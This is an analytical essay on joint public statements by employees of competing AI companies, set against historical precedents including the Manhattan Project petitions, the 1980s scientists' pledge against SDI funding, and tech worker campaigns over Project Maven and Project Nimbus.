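# Joint public statements by employees of competing AI companies on government policy

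## What a joint employee statement is and how it can have an effect

A joint employee statement is a public text that employees of two or more competing companies sign and address to a government, a court or their own employers. In artificial intelligence, most signers work at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The practice is recent among AI staff, but scientists have long petitioned governments about their own work, most famously over the atomic bomb in 1945. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked AI companies to let staff speak openly about risks. By July 2026, more than 1,100 employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing, which means deliberately controlling the speed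 of frontier AI development, including the option to slow it.

Signers usually act in a personal capacity. They name their employer to identify themselves, but their signatures do not commit it to the statement. This distinguishes a joint statement from lobbying, where a company argues for its own position. Shortly before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Anthropic published a company position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Pacing the Frontier* is not formally a company position, even though hundreds of Anthropic employees signed it, including the chief executive.

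A union demand concerns pay, workload or jobs, and goes to the employer who can grant it. The letter by Amazon employees that Fortune (2025) described is close to this type, because it came from one company's staff, who complained that they had to produce more in less time while the company invested little in their careers. The distinction is not sharp, since the same letter warned about police access to footage from Amazon's Ring doorbells. A whistleblower can act alone and discloses facts, often confidential ones, about a particular danger or breach of law. A joint statement usually reveals no secrets and is newsworthy because of who signed it.

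Joint employee statements are hardest to distinguish from statements by executives and academics. The best-known statement of the latter kind is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023. Its single 22-word sentence called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, explained that a long list of remedies would have diluted the message, according to a news report on the site techyes. Many AI company employees signed, though Time noted that none from Meta were on the list. However, it was not simply a message from staff to their employers, because the signatories also included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, a US congressman and Bill Gates. The executives' involvement also raised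 suspicion, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

### What varies from one statement to another

The 2024 letter went to the companies. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI staff wrote to their own leaders, urging them to refuse government requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing. In March, employees of the two companies supported Anthropic in court with an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case (Fortune, 2026). *Pacing the Frontier* went to a government. The requests also differ in how specific they are. A company can refuse a contract term immediately, but a request to "support an international effort" has no obvious point of completion. Vague requests attract more signers, but make it harder to tell later whether anyone complied.

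Some signers of joint statements withhold their names. Six of the 13 signers in 2024 stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. So did about half of the first 450 or so signers in February 2026, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The *Pacing the Frontier* list, as saved on launch day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), had 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones, or 24% anonymous. This share may be lower because senior managers also signed, which presumably made signing feel safer, though the statement's request was also milder.

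An anonymous signature is credible only if someone has verified it. The organisers of the February letter, who worked for neither company, verified that every signer was a current employee. The Center for AI Safety had its signatories confirm through their work e-mail. That check is reasonable when the boss has also signed, but it is less comfortable for employees signing a text that criticises the boss, because the message passes through the employer's servers.

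### Informing outsiders, informing each other, threatening to leave

A joint statement has no legal force, so any effect has to come through what other people do once they have read it.

A joint statement can have an effect by telling outsiders how the work looks to the people doing it. Legislators and judges cannot see unreleased models or internal forecasts, and a company's lawyers have usually reviewed what it publishes about them. If a thousand employees write that automated AI research might outrun anyone's ability to control the results, that gives outsiders further evidence. The evidence is stronger when signers stand to lose something by speaking. Some have a great deal at stake. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI acknowledged in court in May 2026 that his equity in the company was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026), and two months later he signed *Pacing the Frontier*.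 His signature would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had opposed the statement, but the company's chief scientist signed it too.

A joint statement can also create common knowledge among the signers, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose 80 of 100 engineers privately worry about a project, and each assumes that the rest are content. A confidential e-mail giving each of them the true figure would correct the mistake, but they would still be unsure whether their colleagues had received it and would back an objection. A public list of names would remove that doubt too. The organisers of the 2023 statement gave common knowledge as one of their aims, and so did John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*.

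The same logic applies more strongly between rival firms. The February 2026 letter accused the Pentagon of playing Google and OpenAI off against each other, each afraid that the other would give in. According to the passage quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), this works only while the staff do not know where their counterparts stand. Common knowledge helps people who would hold firm if they knew that others would, but it does little where a company gains by breaking ranks whatever its rivals do, as may well be the case for a slowdown in AI development. Fortune (2026), writing about *Pacing the Frontier*, accordingly stressed verification and rules that bind every company at the same time.

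Finally, staff can threaten to leave. Talent leverage is the bargaining power employees have because they are hard to replace and could join a rival. An open letter shows how many employees are behind the threat, but they can use this leverage without one. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe staff pressure inside one company.

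### Why the first few signatures matter so much

All of these routes need signatures, and most people would rather not sign first. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) is the standard analysis of this problem. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person sees more benefits than drawbacks in joining, and so joins. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he also listed strikes as an application and expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. Employees whose shares or visas depend on their jobs presumably have higher thresholds too.

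An employee's threshold is the number of colleagues who must sign an open letter before that employee will. In a company of 100 employees with thresholds from 0 to 99, one person at each number, the person with threshold 0 signs unprompted. The person with threshold 1 signs next, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, nobody would be willing to sign second and the letter would end with one name, even though the average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51.

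In general, let *F*(*x*) be the share of staff whose threshold is at or below *x*, and *r*(*t*) the share who have signed by time *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

and the process stops at the first point where *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the altered company that point is one signature. But 100 signatures is a resting point too: if everybody signed at once, each would see 99 other names, and nobody's threshold is higher than 99. There is nothing in between at which the process could stall. A second name, from anywhere, would bring in the remaining 98.

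Organisers gather names in private and publish them together so that no signer is exposed alone. They can also tell each prospective signer how many colleagues have already agreed. Signers have to trust the organisers, who for some weeks hold a list that an employer might like to see and that can leak. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signers on its first day, after Bloomberg had reported that it was circulating, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The February 2026 letter gathered more of its signatures in public, growing from just over 200 in Axios' report to nearly 900 by 10 March.

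Small differences in people's thresholds probably matter less in real companies than in the example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced the strict threshold with a probability, so that people sometimes join slightly before their threshold is reached or hold back slightly after it. With the smaller amount of randomness that they used for their main results, an employee with threshold 2 who sees one name has a probability of about 45% of signing in each round. The altered company has two such people, so the chance that at least one of them signs in the next round is about 70%. In their simulations, this small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability that Granovetter had found.

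Granovetter's warning against inferring people's beliefs from the outcome still applies. One of two nearly identical companies can produce a single signature and the other a hundred. The signing share (a company's signatories divided by its number of employees) therefore measures willingness to sign under particular conditions. A low share may hide wide agreement, and a very high share can also mislead, because people who haven't signed stand out once nearly everyone else has.

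### OpenAI, November 2023

The most dramatic use of talent leverage in AI was a letter from the staff of a single company about who should run it, so it was not a joint statement in the sense used here. On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. By the end of Monday 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The board was at first willing to test whether they would leave. Within days Altman was back, and three of the directors who had removed him had lost their seats. Fortune (2023) concluded that OpenAI could not have withstood the exodus.

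The OpenAI employees who threatened to leave may have been bluffing. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* cites a Business Insider report in which a former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff". Wccftech, drawing on the same report, adds that some staff felt pressure to sign. But the people on the other side could not be sure it was a bluff. The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'* summarises testimony from 2026 in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he had been very worried about staff leaving en masse, and Ilya Sutskever, the director who changed sides and signed the letter, said he had feared for OpenAI's survival.

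Few employees will ever have as much leverage as OpenAI's did. Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who came, and Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others over, Atkins (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*. The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, a deal that Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, considered very unlikely to happen without him. She also understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the petition. Top executives signed it, investors wanted the same result, and the board could grant the demand in an afternoon.

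Employees who object to a military contract, or who want a law that their employer opposes, have almost no leverage. They are asking the company to give up revenue, their own shares may lose value if they succeed, and the rival that would hire them may have the same policy. A joint statement partly addresses the last problem, because the rival's employees are asking for the same thing.

### What employers can do, and how to tell whether a statement worked

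Employers can use contracts to keep employees quiet in advance, through confidentiality clauses or non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company. Unvested equity, meaning shares promised to employees who stay long enough, makes leaving expensive. Dismissal is the most direct response, and labour law only partly limits it.

A company can also endorse the statement. OpenAI responded to *Pacing the Frontier* by agreeing that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress (the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the message in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Endorsement makes signing safe and gives the request more weight in Washington. But it also makes the staff's contribution much harder to judge, since the company might have taken the same position without them.

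To tell whether a statement had an effect, one has to know what its signers asked for, what changed afterwards, and whether that would have changed anyway. There is good evidence that the 2023 OpenAI letter had an effect. Employees asked for Altman's return and got it within days, and Sutskever's testimony suggests that fear the company would collapse moved at least one director. But Microsoft and the investors were also pressing for his return, and the employees' threat to leave would have been far weaker without Microsoft's job offers.

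The effect of the extinction-risk statement is harder to judge because it proposed no measure that a government could adopt or reject. Time reported that the G7 countries were due to discuss technical standards for AI that same week, that EU lawmakers were already working on the AI Act, and that Altman had already called for global regulation. Later regulation is therefore weak evidence that the statement worked. The statement's narrower aim was to make it easier to voice such worries in public, and it probably achieved much of that simply by getting those people to sign.

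## Scientists' petitions on the atomic bomb and missile defence

In the summer of 1945, scientists on the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme that built the atomic bomb, tried and failed to influence how the government would use it. Within months, many of them campaigned publicly against a bill on the control of atomic energy, and Congress passed a different one. Forty years later, thousands of American physicists and engineers refused money for President Reagan's missile defence programme. Nearly all of these scientists and engineers worked for the government or for universities, so their texts are forerunners of the joint employee statement. A letter from 1986 may be the first real example.

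### The Franck Report and the government's answer

Much of the dissent came from the project's Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago. In June 1945 seven of its scientists, under the physicist James Franck, submitted *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) to the government. They expected an arms race after the war and argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, because scientists abroad knew the basic physics and the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium in its territory. Building more bombs than anyone else would not make the country safe, since an enemy who struck first could still destroy its cities. Only an international agreement with real inspections could make it safe, and other countries would not trust a government that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly released it on Japan. The scientists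 therefore recommended that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

Franck's committee did not rule out using the bomb on Japan after a demonstration, if the allies and the American public approved. For readers who thought international control was unrealistic, it also argued that if a race was inevitable, the United States should put off even a demonstration, because other governments would start late and half-heartedly while they were unsure that a bomb would work. The committee guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

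The Interim Committee, which advised the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, on atomic policy, had a scientific panel of four: Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. On 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they acknowledged that their colleagues disagreed about the bomb's first use. They sided with those who favoured military use, writing that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war", but recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon beforehand. They also denied having any special competence in political or military problems, although they had just given advice on them.

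The panel's response did not really answer Franck's argument. *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) points out that the panel changed the audience for the demonstration from the allies to the Japanese government. Franck's committee wanted a demonstration mainly to make a later treaty possible, and the panel rejected it on the grounds that it would not end the war. The Interim Committee agreed with the panel on 21 June, according to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. The Interim Committee wanted the bomb used as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings.

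### Szilard's petition, Oak Ridge and the Chicago poll

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, had drafted the 1939 letter from Albert Einstein that urged President Roosevelt to develop atomic power. He now wanted scientists to go on record against bombing Japanese cities. His first petition, dated 3 July, asked President Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in that phase of the war. According to the notes to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, 59 people at Chicago signed it. In a cover letter of 4 July to colleagues at the project's other sites, Szilard wrote that people condemned Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and that the scientists would have less excuse for staying silent.

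Some colleagues objected to the wording, and Szilard softened it to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the first test explosion. It conceded that atomic attacks might be effective warfare, but asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Seventy people signed, from an assistant director of the laboratory to a technician. That was 11 more than had signed the earlier version, which called for a flat prohibition.

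The Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, and Japan did not accept them. The US government could therefore argue that it had met much of the petition's main condition, although the declaration did not mention the atomic bomb or settle the emperor's future.

At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, at least 67 people signed a separate petition. They asked the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon, and to give Japan time to reconsider, before using it without restriction. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Howard Gest, one of the Oak Ridge signers, reports finding about 152 signatures on three petitions in the National Archives. There might have been more, but according to the Nuclear Museum, military authorities stopped the circulation at Oak Ridge because the petition implied that the project had a usable weapon. At Los Alamos, where the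 bombs were being assembled, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of collecting signatures.

Compton also had the Chicago scientists polled that month. Each voter put the number of their preferred option in an envelope, and about two thirds of the eligible academic staff took part. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) gives the results.

| Option | Votes | Share |
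|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
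| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Oak Ridge district for the Army, added the top two rows of the poll results and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960 U.S. News and World Report added the second and third rows and found that 72% wanted a demonstration first. Both counts include the 69 people who chose a "military demonstration in Japan". The poll did not define that phrase, which could have meant an attack on a naval base or an explosion over an empty bay. But only 15% chose the option closest to what the government did.

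The poll also shows how much a count of dissenters depends on the choices offered. Only 19 voters chose an option that excluded military use, whereas 59 people had signed Szilard's first petition against it. The two groups may not have overlapped fully, but the difference more likely arose because the poll offered compromises and the petition did not.

### Why the petition never reached the president

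Szilard's colleagues pressed him to use official channels. On 19 July he reluctantly gave the signed sheets to Compton, and asked that only the person authorised to open the president's mail open the envelope. Compton passed them to Nichols, who sent them on 25 July to General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the project. Groves's office delivered them to Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still abroad and five days before the first bomb fell on Hiroshima.

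Nichols had recommended forwarding the papers to Truman "with the proper comments" because he thought this would help confine the scientists to proper channels. He told Groves that the papers, taken together, generally supported the existing plans. Stimson's office did not forward them. In a memorandum of May 1946, which Gest reproduces, Captain Gordon Arneson gave three reasons: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been free to express their views through the scientific panel, and the president was out of the country. The second reason is weak, because the panel had summarised the dissenters' view in a single sentence and then rejected it.

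When Szilard tried to publish the petition after Hiroshima, Groves had it classified again. An officer told Szilard that readers might otherwise conclude there had been dissension in the project. The government released the petition only in 1958. Officials also drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often noted when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who edited the archival text of Szilard's petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate against signers. That seems plausible, although many wartime jobs were ending anyway.

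Historians and other writers disagree about whether the scientists could have changed anything. Kutchesfahani (2020), in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, argues that the bombings might not have happened if the government had heeded the Franck Report. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Gest quotes with approval, thinks that by 1945 the project's momentum was too great. The historian Gar Alperovitz holds that the government used the bomb to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union. If so, a petition about surrender terms would not have addressed the government's reason for using it.

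Bernstein's view seems the strongest, because similar arguments did reach Truman. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, dissented from the Interim Committee's advice to give no warning, then met the president and argued that an invasion would be unnecessary. Truman later told his adviser Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. Szilard said in 1960 that he had not expected to change the outcome. Secrecy kept Truman from reading the petition, but he probably would have used the bomb even if he had read it.

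### The campaign over the Atomic Energy Act

After Hiroshima, the government needed a law on who would control atomic energy. The May-Johnson bill, which grew out of the Interim Committee's recommendations, gave wide powers to a new commission and allowed for military control. It also proposed prison terms of up to ten years for breaches of secrecy, according to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Groves and two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, testified for the bill in October 1945.

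Many of the project's scientists were appalled. They testified in Congress and spoke to the press, and some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown, as Time's *The Guilty Men* reported. The House Military Affairs Committee, flooded with their protests, began to overhaul the bill. Truman withdrew his support for it before the end of November, according to the American Physical Society. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, secured a special Senate committee, which he chaired, and on 20 December he introduced a substitute bill barring military control.

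Groves objected that McMahon's bill had weak security provisions and put atomic weapons in civilian custody, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an Energy Department history. The Senate nevertheless passed the bill on 1 June 1946, and Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August, a year after the petition reached Stimson's office.

The scientists were in a better position by October 1945, though they were not much more persuasive than in July. In July a few officials had already decided to use the bomb, and only people in the chain of command could read the objections. By October the public knew about the bomb, Congress had not yet voted, and opponents of the bill could demand to be heard. They also had an ally in McMahon, who could move the hearings to a friendlier committee. They built organisations that outlived the bill, including the Federation of American Scientists and the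 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which printed the declassified Franck Report in May 1946.

The American Physical Society credits the physicists with shaping the next half-century of science in government. Their influence is easier to trace here than in 1945, since the committee's retreat directly followed the protests. But EBSCO's summary partly credits the news media for the fuller hearings, and a history from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge notes that several legislators also opposed the bill. The victory was partial, since a spying case in February 1946 led to changes in the secrecy provisions, and the international control that Franck's committee had wanted most never came about.

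### The pledge against Star Wars money

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, which led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as quoted by the American Physical Society. The signers believed SDI's backers were courting prestigious universities to win votes in Congress, and they wanted to deny the programme legitimacy. The society's *Interface with the Public* observes that they could have refused the money silently, so the pledge was mainly a way to communicate their opposition.

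Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by May 1986, including majorities in 59 physics departments. One of the organisers told the Los Angeles Times for *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* that the signers made up 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. Physics Today had reported earlier that 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed by the end of September 1985. Jack Ruina had deep concerns about SDI's goals but objected to the boycott, warning against putting pressure on colleagues in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*.

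A pledge attracts people who already agree with it, but a separate poll showed that the signers of this one were not a fringe. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid a polling firm to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. They considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. Basic research was the kind of SDI work universities were most likely to do.

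The pledge had little effect as a boycott. The Pentagon's SDI office told the Los Angeles Times that it had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could pay for only 10% of them. Its chief scientist said most signers worked in irrelevant fields. He had an interest in playing down the pledge, but an organiser also conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work.

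Any larger effect has to show up in what Congress did. John Kogut, who started the Illinois petition, wrote in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the campaign had convinced many members of Congress. The budget lends some support to this claim. The figures below are in billions of dollars and come from the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*, except for the last column, which is calculated from them.

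| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 82% |

Congress was cutting SDI funding requests before the pledge could have had any effect. It passed the 1985 budget in 1984, and a House panel proposed cutting $1.2 billion from the 1986 request when the signature drive was only starting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel OKs $1.2-Billion Cut in 'Star War' Funds Request*. The share of the requested funding that Congress granted later fell by about nine percentage points. If it had stayed at 76%, SDI would have received roughly $0.4 billion more per year in 1987 and 1988.

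That is a reasonable guess at the most the pledge could have achieved in those two years, and other causes must account for part of it. In *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*, Scribner points to anger in Congress at the administration's reinterpretation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and to expert studies that cast doubt on the technology. Meanwhile, the programme's Defense Department funding rose from $1.0 billion in 1984 to $3.2 billion in 1987, according to testimony by Robert Hale of the Congressional Budget Office (Hale, 1987).

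Assessments differ partly because they use different measures. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress's SDI Cuts Deserve a Bush Veto* complained that SDI had received only half of the $26 billion planned for its first five years. The opposition looks formidable by that measure, but weak if funding is compared with the previous year's budget. The scholarly paper *Discursive Choices* treats the boycott as a social movement and argues that the scientists' choice of language helped them challenge military research at universities. They may well have had more influence there than on the size of the programme.

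### The laboratory letter of 1986

Scientists at industrial and government laboratories could not easily join the pledge. They rarely controlled where their funding came from, and for some of them, Physics Today noted, pledging might mean promising to resign. So a group of them instead wrote an open letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. Its sponsors (Anderson, Backus and colleagues, 1986) included John Backus of IBM, who invented the programming language Fortran, and Kenneth Thompson of AT&T Bell Laboratories, who co-wrote the Unix operating system. They gave their affiliations for identification only. The letter eventually had 2,100 signers from 81 laboratories, according to Fisher in *Feedback*.

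IBM and AT&T were competing in the computer market by then, so the letter arguably meets the definition of a joint employee statement, nearly 40 years before the AI letters. It differs from most of those letters in that SDI was a small matter for either company, and a signer from IBM was not asking Congress to restrain IBM's main business.

### Where the comparison with private companies fails

The Manhattan Project's scientists were petitioning their own employer, the government. Szilard had no one above the president to appeal to, while employees of an AI company can appeal to a legislature or a court. The Army could also classify his petition, which a company cannot do to an open letter.

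Szilard and his colleagues also had no leverage from their skills. They had no rival American bomb project to join, and the Army already had a working weapon by the time they signed. A frontier AI company, by contrast, still needs its researchers to build its next model.

The university scientists of 1986 were freer than either group. A tenured professor who turned down an SDI grant kept the job and could look for money elsewhere, and none of the scientists owned shares that would lose value if Congress followed their advice. They still faced some risk, since Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, had told the Senate that he did not want to fund outspoken critics of the department's aims.

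Congress funded the Strategic Defense Initiative and could slow it in any year by cutting its budget. Investors and customers fund frontier AI, so legislators who agree with AI company employees would have to pass a new law.

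## Technology workers' campaigns against government contracts, 2016 to 2025

The scientists who refused funding from the Strategic Defense Initiative ("Star Wars") in the 1980s mostly worked at universities. Employees of private technology companies began to organise against government projects in the late 2010s, usually by asking their own employer to turn down a customer. They won some early victories, most notably at Google in 2018. By 2024 Google was dismissing staff who protested against a contract, and in 2025 it dropped the promise about weapons that it had made after the 2018 campaign.

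### The Never Again pledge

In November 2015 Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, said he would "certainly implement" a database tracking Muslims in the United States. After he won, his transition team suggested reviving an earlier registration programme for some immigrants. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) reports that 24 of the 25 countries on that programme's list had Muslim majorities. Leigh Honeywell, a security manager at the software company Slack, discussed the plans at a meeting with other technologists and left wondering how staff could influence their companies, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation. She and others drafted the Never Again pledge and published it on 13 December 2016, the day before Trump met technology executives.

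The signers promised not to help build databases that the US government could use to target people by race, religion or national origin. They also promised to press their own companies to collect and keep less data, to speak out if they found misuse they could not stop, and to resign if an employer tried to force them to take part. According to Fortune (2016), they also refused to assist in mass deportations.

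The pledge had about 60 signatures on the day it was released, by the ACLU's count, and more than 500 a day later, according to Mic's *Tech workers vow not to build Muslim registry*. Honeywell (2016) gave the total as 2,678 on 23 December, and it eventually reached 2,843. The signatories included employees of Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. The organisers checked the signatures by hand. They explain in neveragain.tech's *About the pledge organizers* that they wanted a promise of specific action because "empty gestures can prevent people from taking real substantive action".

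When the pledge appeared, Twitter was the only one of nine companies surveyed by the news site The Intercept to have publicly refused to help with a registry. Facebook, Apple, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Uber and others later made similar commitments, and the Trump administration did not pursue the registry. Boag and colleagues count this as a success for the staff. The pledge probably did influence the companies, since their commitments came soon after it and addressed the same issue. But the commitments were also easy to make, because no company had a registry contract to lose.

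There is less reason to think that the pledge stopped the registry itself. The Christian Science Monitor's *True menace or 'straw man'?* reported doubts at the time about whether a registry was a serious prospect. The Intercept's list also included government contractors such as Booz Allen Hamilton, which could have built a database without Google's help. The administration's best-known early measure against Muslim immigration was a ban on entry from seven countries, which did not require software engineers.

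### Project Maven

In April 2017 the US Defense Department created a team to speed up its use of machine learning. Google signed a $9 million contract to work on the team's Project Maven, which used AI to interpret drone footage and could help improve the targeting of strikes. The sum was tiny for Google, but many people saw Maven as a trial run for JEDI, a $10 billion military cloud computing contract.

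The public learned of Google's role in March 2018. In April, employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, according to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*. Counts of the signatures range from 3,000 in Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) to 5,000 in Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2024), probably because people kept signing for weeks. Most accounts give about 4,000. That was roughly 5% of Google's workforce, based on Boag and colleagues' statement that 20,000 people were just over a quarter of it later that year.

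Google first defended the contract. A spokesman said that most people had signed before the company had a chance to explain the work, which it called "non-offensive", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. The Week's *Project Maven* quotes another spokesperson as saying that the software flagged images for human review and was intended to save lives. The protest continued. Silicon Republic's *Google staff resign in protest of continuing military collaboration* reported that about 400 academics and researchers published a letter supporting the staff, and that close to a dozen employees resigned.

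Nine respected engineers in Google's cloud division may have had as much influence as the 4,000. They refused to build an "air gap", a physical separation between machines holding government data and all others. Google needed one to compete for sensitive government work, and without it would have been at a serious disadvantage against Amazon and Microsoft in bidding for defence contracts. Other engineers could have built it, since it was not technically very difficult, but Boag and colleagues argue that Google did not want to alienate or go around these nine.

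In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the Maven contract. A week later it published its AI principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. In October it withdrew from the bidding for JEDI.

Google's employees almost certainly caused its decision to leave Maven. Google had been defending the contract only weeks before, the employees' demand was specific, and there is no sign that the Pentagon wanted Google to leave. But the employees got less than they had asked for. Google let the contract run to its end, and its new rule on weapons was narrower than a ban on all warfare technology. If Maven only flagged images for human review, as Google maintained, the rule might have permitted it.

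### Maven without Google, and Google without its promise

In their letter, the Google employees anticipated the objection that other companies would do the work anyway. They replied that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation did not make Maven any less risky for Google, whose motto, "Don't Be Evil", and billions of users set it apart (Common Dreams, 2018). This argument concerns Google's reputation and responsibility, so it holds even if the project goes ahead without Google.

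Project Maven went ahead. More than 100 companies had attended an industry event on it in October 2017 (Fortune, 2018), so the Pentagon had plenty of alternatives to Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company that already sold to the military, became the best-known contractor. The employees had changed what Google did, but with little visible effect on what the Defense Department could buy. Belfield thought in 2020 that the campaign had paused relations between the US military and technology companies, and had perhaps complicated them lastingly.

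On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons, less than seven years after adopting it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025). Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that the company also dropped its pledge on surveillance. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two senior Google executives, cited global competition for leadership in AI and an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape", and wrote that democracies should lead the technology's development, according to the Jersey Evening Post (2025).

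In 2019 Hassabis had advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet". In an interview that Belfield quotes, he said that researchers were scarce and so had a lot of power individually. The principles had come about because staff used that power, but they remained company policy, which management could withdraw without anyone else's consent.

### The Nimbus dismissals

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. Workers from both companies opposed it through a group called No Tech for Apartheid. On 16 April 2024, some of them held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California that lasted nearly ten hours (Alba and Love, 2024). Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day, according to Axios' *Google fires 28 employees over protest of cloud contract with Israel*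 (2024), and about 20 more the following week. The organisers put the total number of dismissals at about 50, a figure Google declined to confirm to National Review.

The dismissed workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects private-sector employees who act together over their working conditions. They argued that building software for sale to governments was one of those conditions, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Fired Google Workers Who Protested Israel Deal File Complaint With Labor Board* (2024). Nine of them later brought a class action on behalf of everyone Google had dismissed over the protest, Courthouse News reported.

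The job market may explain the difference from 2018. Berger (2024) connected the dismissals with the end of a "golden age" for tech workers that had begun in 2010. If other employers are hiring less, a threat to leave is weaker. In 2020, Belfield wrote that staff owed much of their success to a shortage of AI specialists, and warned that a growing supply of graduates could erode it unless demand grew as fast.

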